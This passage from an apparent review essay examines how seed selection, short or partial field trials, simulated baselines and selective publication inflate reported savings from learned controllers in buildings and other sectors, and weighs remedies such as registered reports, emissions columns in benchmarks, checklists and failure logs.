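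Luck in training can also inflate results. Each training run starts from a random number, the *seed*, and copies that differ only in their seed can behave very differently. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, Agarwal and colleagues (2021) found that when researchers compare average scores from five runs on a set of Atari games, noise looks like an improvement more than half the time. Several widely cited advances vanished or reversed once they accounted for this uncertainty. A team that trains five copies and reports only the best overstates its result further. The best of five equally good copies scores on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, so if the standard deviation is 3 points of energy saving, the reported saving is about 3.5 points too high on average.

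### Field trials in buildings

Khabbazi and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that study design inflates results. They reviewed 104 peer-reviewed papers describing 206 tests of advanced control in real buildings. Most of the tests used predictive control, which plans ahead with a model of the building, and only 16 of the papers used reinforcement learning. But the weaknesses they found are in the trials themselves and would affect either kind of controller.

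They compared the savings reported under different protocols, giving longer tests more weight:

| Choice in the trial | Reported saving | Alternative | Reported saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control part of a commercial building | 27% of energy | Control all of it | 13% |
| Control part of a commercial building | 26% of cost | Control all of it | 12% |
| Test a home for less than a week | 57% of cost | Test for a week or longer | 22% |

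Tests that compared the real building with a *simulated* old controller also reported larger savings than tests that measured the old controller. Khabbazi and colleagues suggest two reasons. Errors in building models are often as large as the 10 to 20% that advanced control typically saves, and researchers tune the models by hand. A researcher under pressure to publish may, without intending to cheat, stop tuning once the simulated old controller uses enough energy to make the new one look good.

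Small trials therefore report the largest effects, just as in the brain-disorder studies. But Khabbazi and colleagues have a physical explanation for much of this pattern. A controller that lets a building cool down uses heat stored in the walls, and a short test misses the energy needed later to replace it. Part of the gap would exist even if every trial had been published, so the gap can't serve as an estimate of publication bias.

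Excluding short tests, partial tests and tests with simulated baselines left 53 tests from 29% of the papers. The average energy saving in these was still 22% in homes and 15% in commercial buildings. This suggests that the controllers do save energy and that flaws in the test protocols explain only part of the reported benefit.

These filters can't recover studies that were never published, and whether that matters depends on how noisy the trials are. Selective publication could make a true saving of 2% look like 15% if the standard error were 6.3 points, but not if it were 4. Only 9% of the papers gave a confidence interval, so for most trials readers can't tell whether selection could have had that effect. The month-long trial in Indiana did give one, and its width implies a standard error of about 9 points. If only significant gains from trials that noisy were published, a true saving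 of 2% would appear on average as 21.5%. The Indiana result may well be right, but a collection of such trials could show large savings even if the controllers saved very little.

Studies give less attention to environmental harm than to savings, and most of the battery and line-switching studies described earlier did not report emissions. *Reinforcement learning for control and optimization*, a review of learned control in real buildings, found no long-term studies and no systematic ethical analysis, and it criticises the focus on heating or cooling alone. Even if every team published all its results, the studies of real buildings would not show slow damage or damage to other systems.

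### Fisheries and forestry

It is unclear whether anyone has made similar counts for fisheries or forestry. The usual statistical tests for publication bias would work poorly there because they need about ten or more comparable studies, and the few groups that develop learned fishing and tree-felling policies score them in different units.

All of the work is simulated, so every team can easily rerun its experiments, which makes it easier to report only the favourable results. There are so few groups that two or three abandoned projects could change the overall conclusion. However, some of the published results are unflattering, such as the walleye yields and the standard *BoreaRL* controller's permafrost scores.

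Researchers can fill in a measurement missing from a simulation study by rerunning the published simulator and policy, provided that the code is still available and the simulator includes the species in question. They can't do the same for a physical trial, such as a cooling trial that ended three years ago without metering its water use.

### Reasons to think the bias is smaller

Researchers do publish results in which learned controllers perform badly. *Real-world validation of safe reinforcement learning, model predictive control and decision tree-based home energy management systems* (Ruddick, Ceusters and colleagues, 2024) compared four methods on real electrical installations that reproduced four houses, each with a battery and solar panels. Simple rules, predictive control and an automatically designed decision tree came within 0.6% of each other in cost. The reinforcement-learning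 controller cost 25.5% more, a figure the paper reports in its abstract. The controller was still training at the time, so the result reflects the cost of learning during operation more than the performance of a finished controller.

Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues describe another case, in which a learned controller used 29% more energy in simulation than an ideal predictive controller that kept the temperature equally well. The researchers reported this and still tested the learned controller in a real building. Over a two-month cooling season, it controlled the temperature 68% better than the best conventional rule without using more energy. Khabbazi and colleagues' list also includes a study of nine American houses in which the change in energy use ranged from a 91% saving to a 30% increase.

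The 79% figure from fluid dynamics may not carry over either. A faster solver is useful only if it beats the best solver available, whereas a building owner wants to know whether a new controller beats the one already installed, even if that one is badly tuned. A mediocre baseline is therefore appropriate for the owner's decision. It is not enough to show that the gain came from learning, because an engineer might have achieved the same gain by spending an afternoon retuning the old controller.

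Selection for publication can also exaggerate environmental harm, because a paper about side effects is more interesting when it finds some. Pan and colleagues wrote their nine rewards to be flawed, and a study that tried nine sensible rewards and found no harm would have been harder to publish. Studies of control performance probably understate how often controllers do harm, while studies of side effects may overstate it, and the same controller rarely appears in both.

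### Would the proposed cures work?

The best-tested remedy for overstated success is the *registered report*. Researchers submit their question and method before they have results, reviewers judge the plan, and the journal commits to publishing the results whatever they are. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* cites a comparison by Scheel and colleagues (2021) in psychology, where 96% of 152 ordinary papers reported a positive result but only 44% of 71 registered reports did. The gap is very large, though some of it may exist because researchers choose the format for ideas they are less sure of.

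McGreivy and Hakim want machine-learning journals and conferences to accept registered reports, in which reviewers assess a study's plan before the experiment is run. This would suit field trials of controllers, because a building manager knows when the trial began. It would work poorly for simulations, because a team can run the experiment first and write the plan afterwards. The plan also commits a team to report only what it lists, so reviewers would have to insist that it include the baseline and the outcomes the controller isn't rewarded for. Readers could then tell if a promised emissions figure was missing.

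A second cure is to require environmental columns in benchmarks. The Darmstadt group did something like this when it scored every controller on CO2 as well as cost. *SINERGYM* (2024), an open testbed for building controllers, already aims at fair comparison and reproducible results, and a standard emissions column could be added there. Useful columns would differ by sector:

| Benchmark | Column | What has to change first |
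|---|---|---|
| Battery | CO2 from marginal emissions | The simulator needs hourly emission rates beside its prices |
| Grid | CO2, and wind and solar power curtailed | Each generator needs a fuel |
| Dam | Lowest hourly flow, and fastest fall in water level | Daily simulators need hourly steps |
| Fishery | Lowest level that each species reaches | Single-species simulators need predators and bycatch |
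| Forest | Volume of thick deadwood | The growth model has to track dead trees |

Once a measure counts towards a ranking, teams will tune for it. This is welcome if the measure is sound but harmful if it isn't, as with a battery schedule that looks clean when judged by average emissions. Reporting these measures is also harder than it sounds, because in most rows of the table somebody has to rebuild the simulator first.

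Checklists are a less expensive option. Khabbazi and colleagues published one as an open spreadsheet and asked editors and reviewers to look for it with each submission. It covers the test protocol and background details such as the electricity tariff, the building and the climate, but not emissions, which would be easy to add. However, checklists depend on enforcement, and those already used by machine-learning conferences have not made exact replication common.

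A shared log of failures would include results that never become papers. *Reproducibility* (2025) lists reasons these results go unpublished: reviewers reject them, they take time to write up, few people cite them, and funders prefer success. It recommends funding workshops that accept them. In 1976, the United States set up a confidential system for reporting aviation safety problems, run by NASA so that pilots don't have to report to their own regulator. Battery traders and utilities would probably need similar confidentiality, since a failure log reveals how their software works.

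Researchers might disclose their abandoned trials if asked. When Khabbazi and colleagues wrote to 32 authors for details missing from their papers, 26 replied. Nobody seems to have asked the same people how many trials they had abandoned, which would be an easy way to start estimating the bias.

A log would still contain only the failures that somebody noticed, and people would rarely notice a rise in emissions. It would also lack the number of controllers in use, which readers need to interpret a count of failures. Forty failures would be alarming among 50 controllers but not among 50,000. To provide the total number of controllers, operators would have to register each trial before it starts, as drug companies do, and record its outcome.
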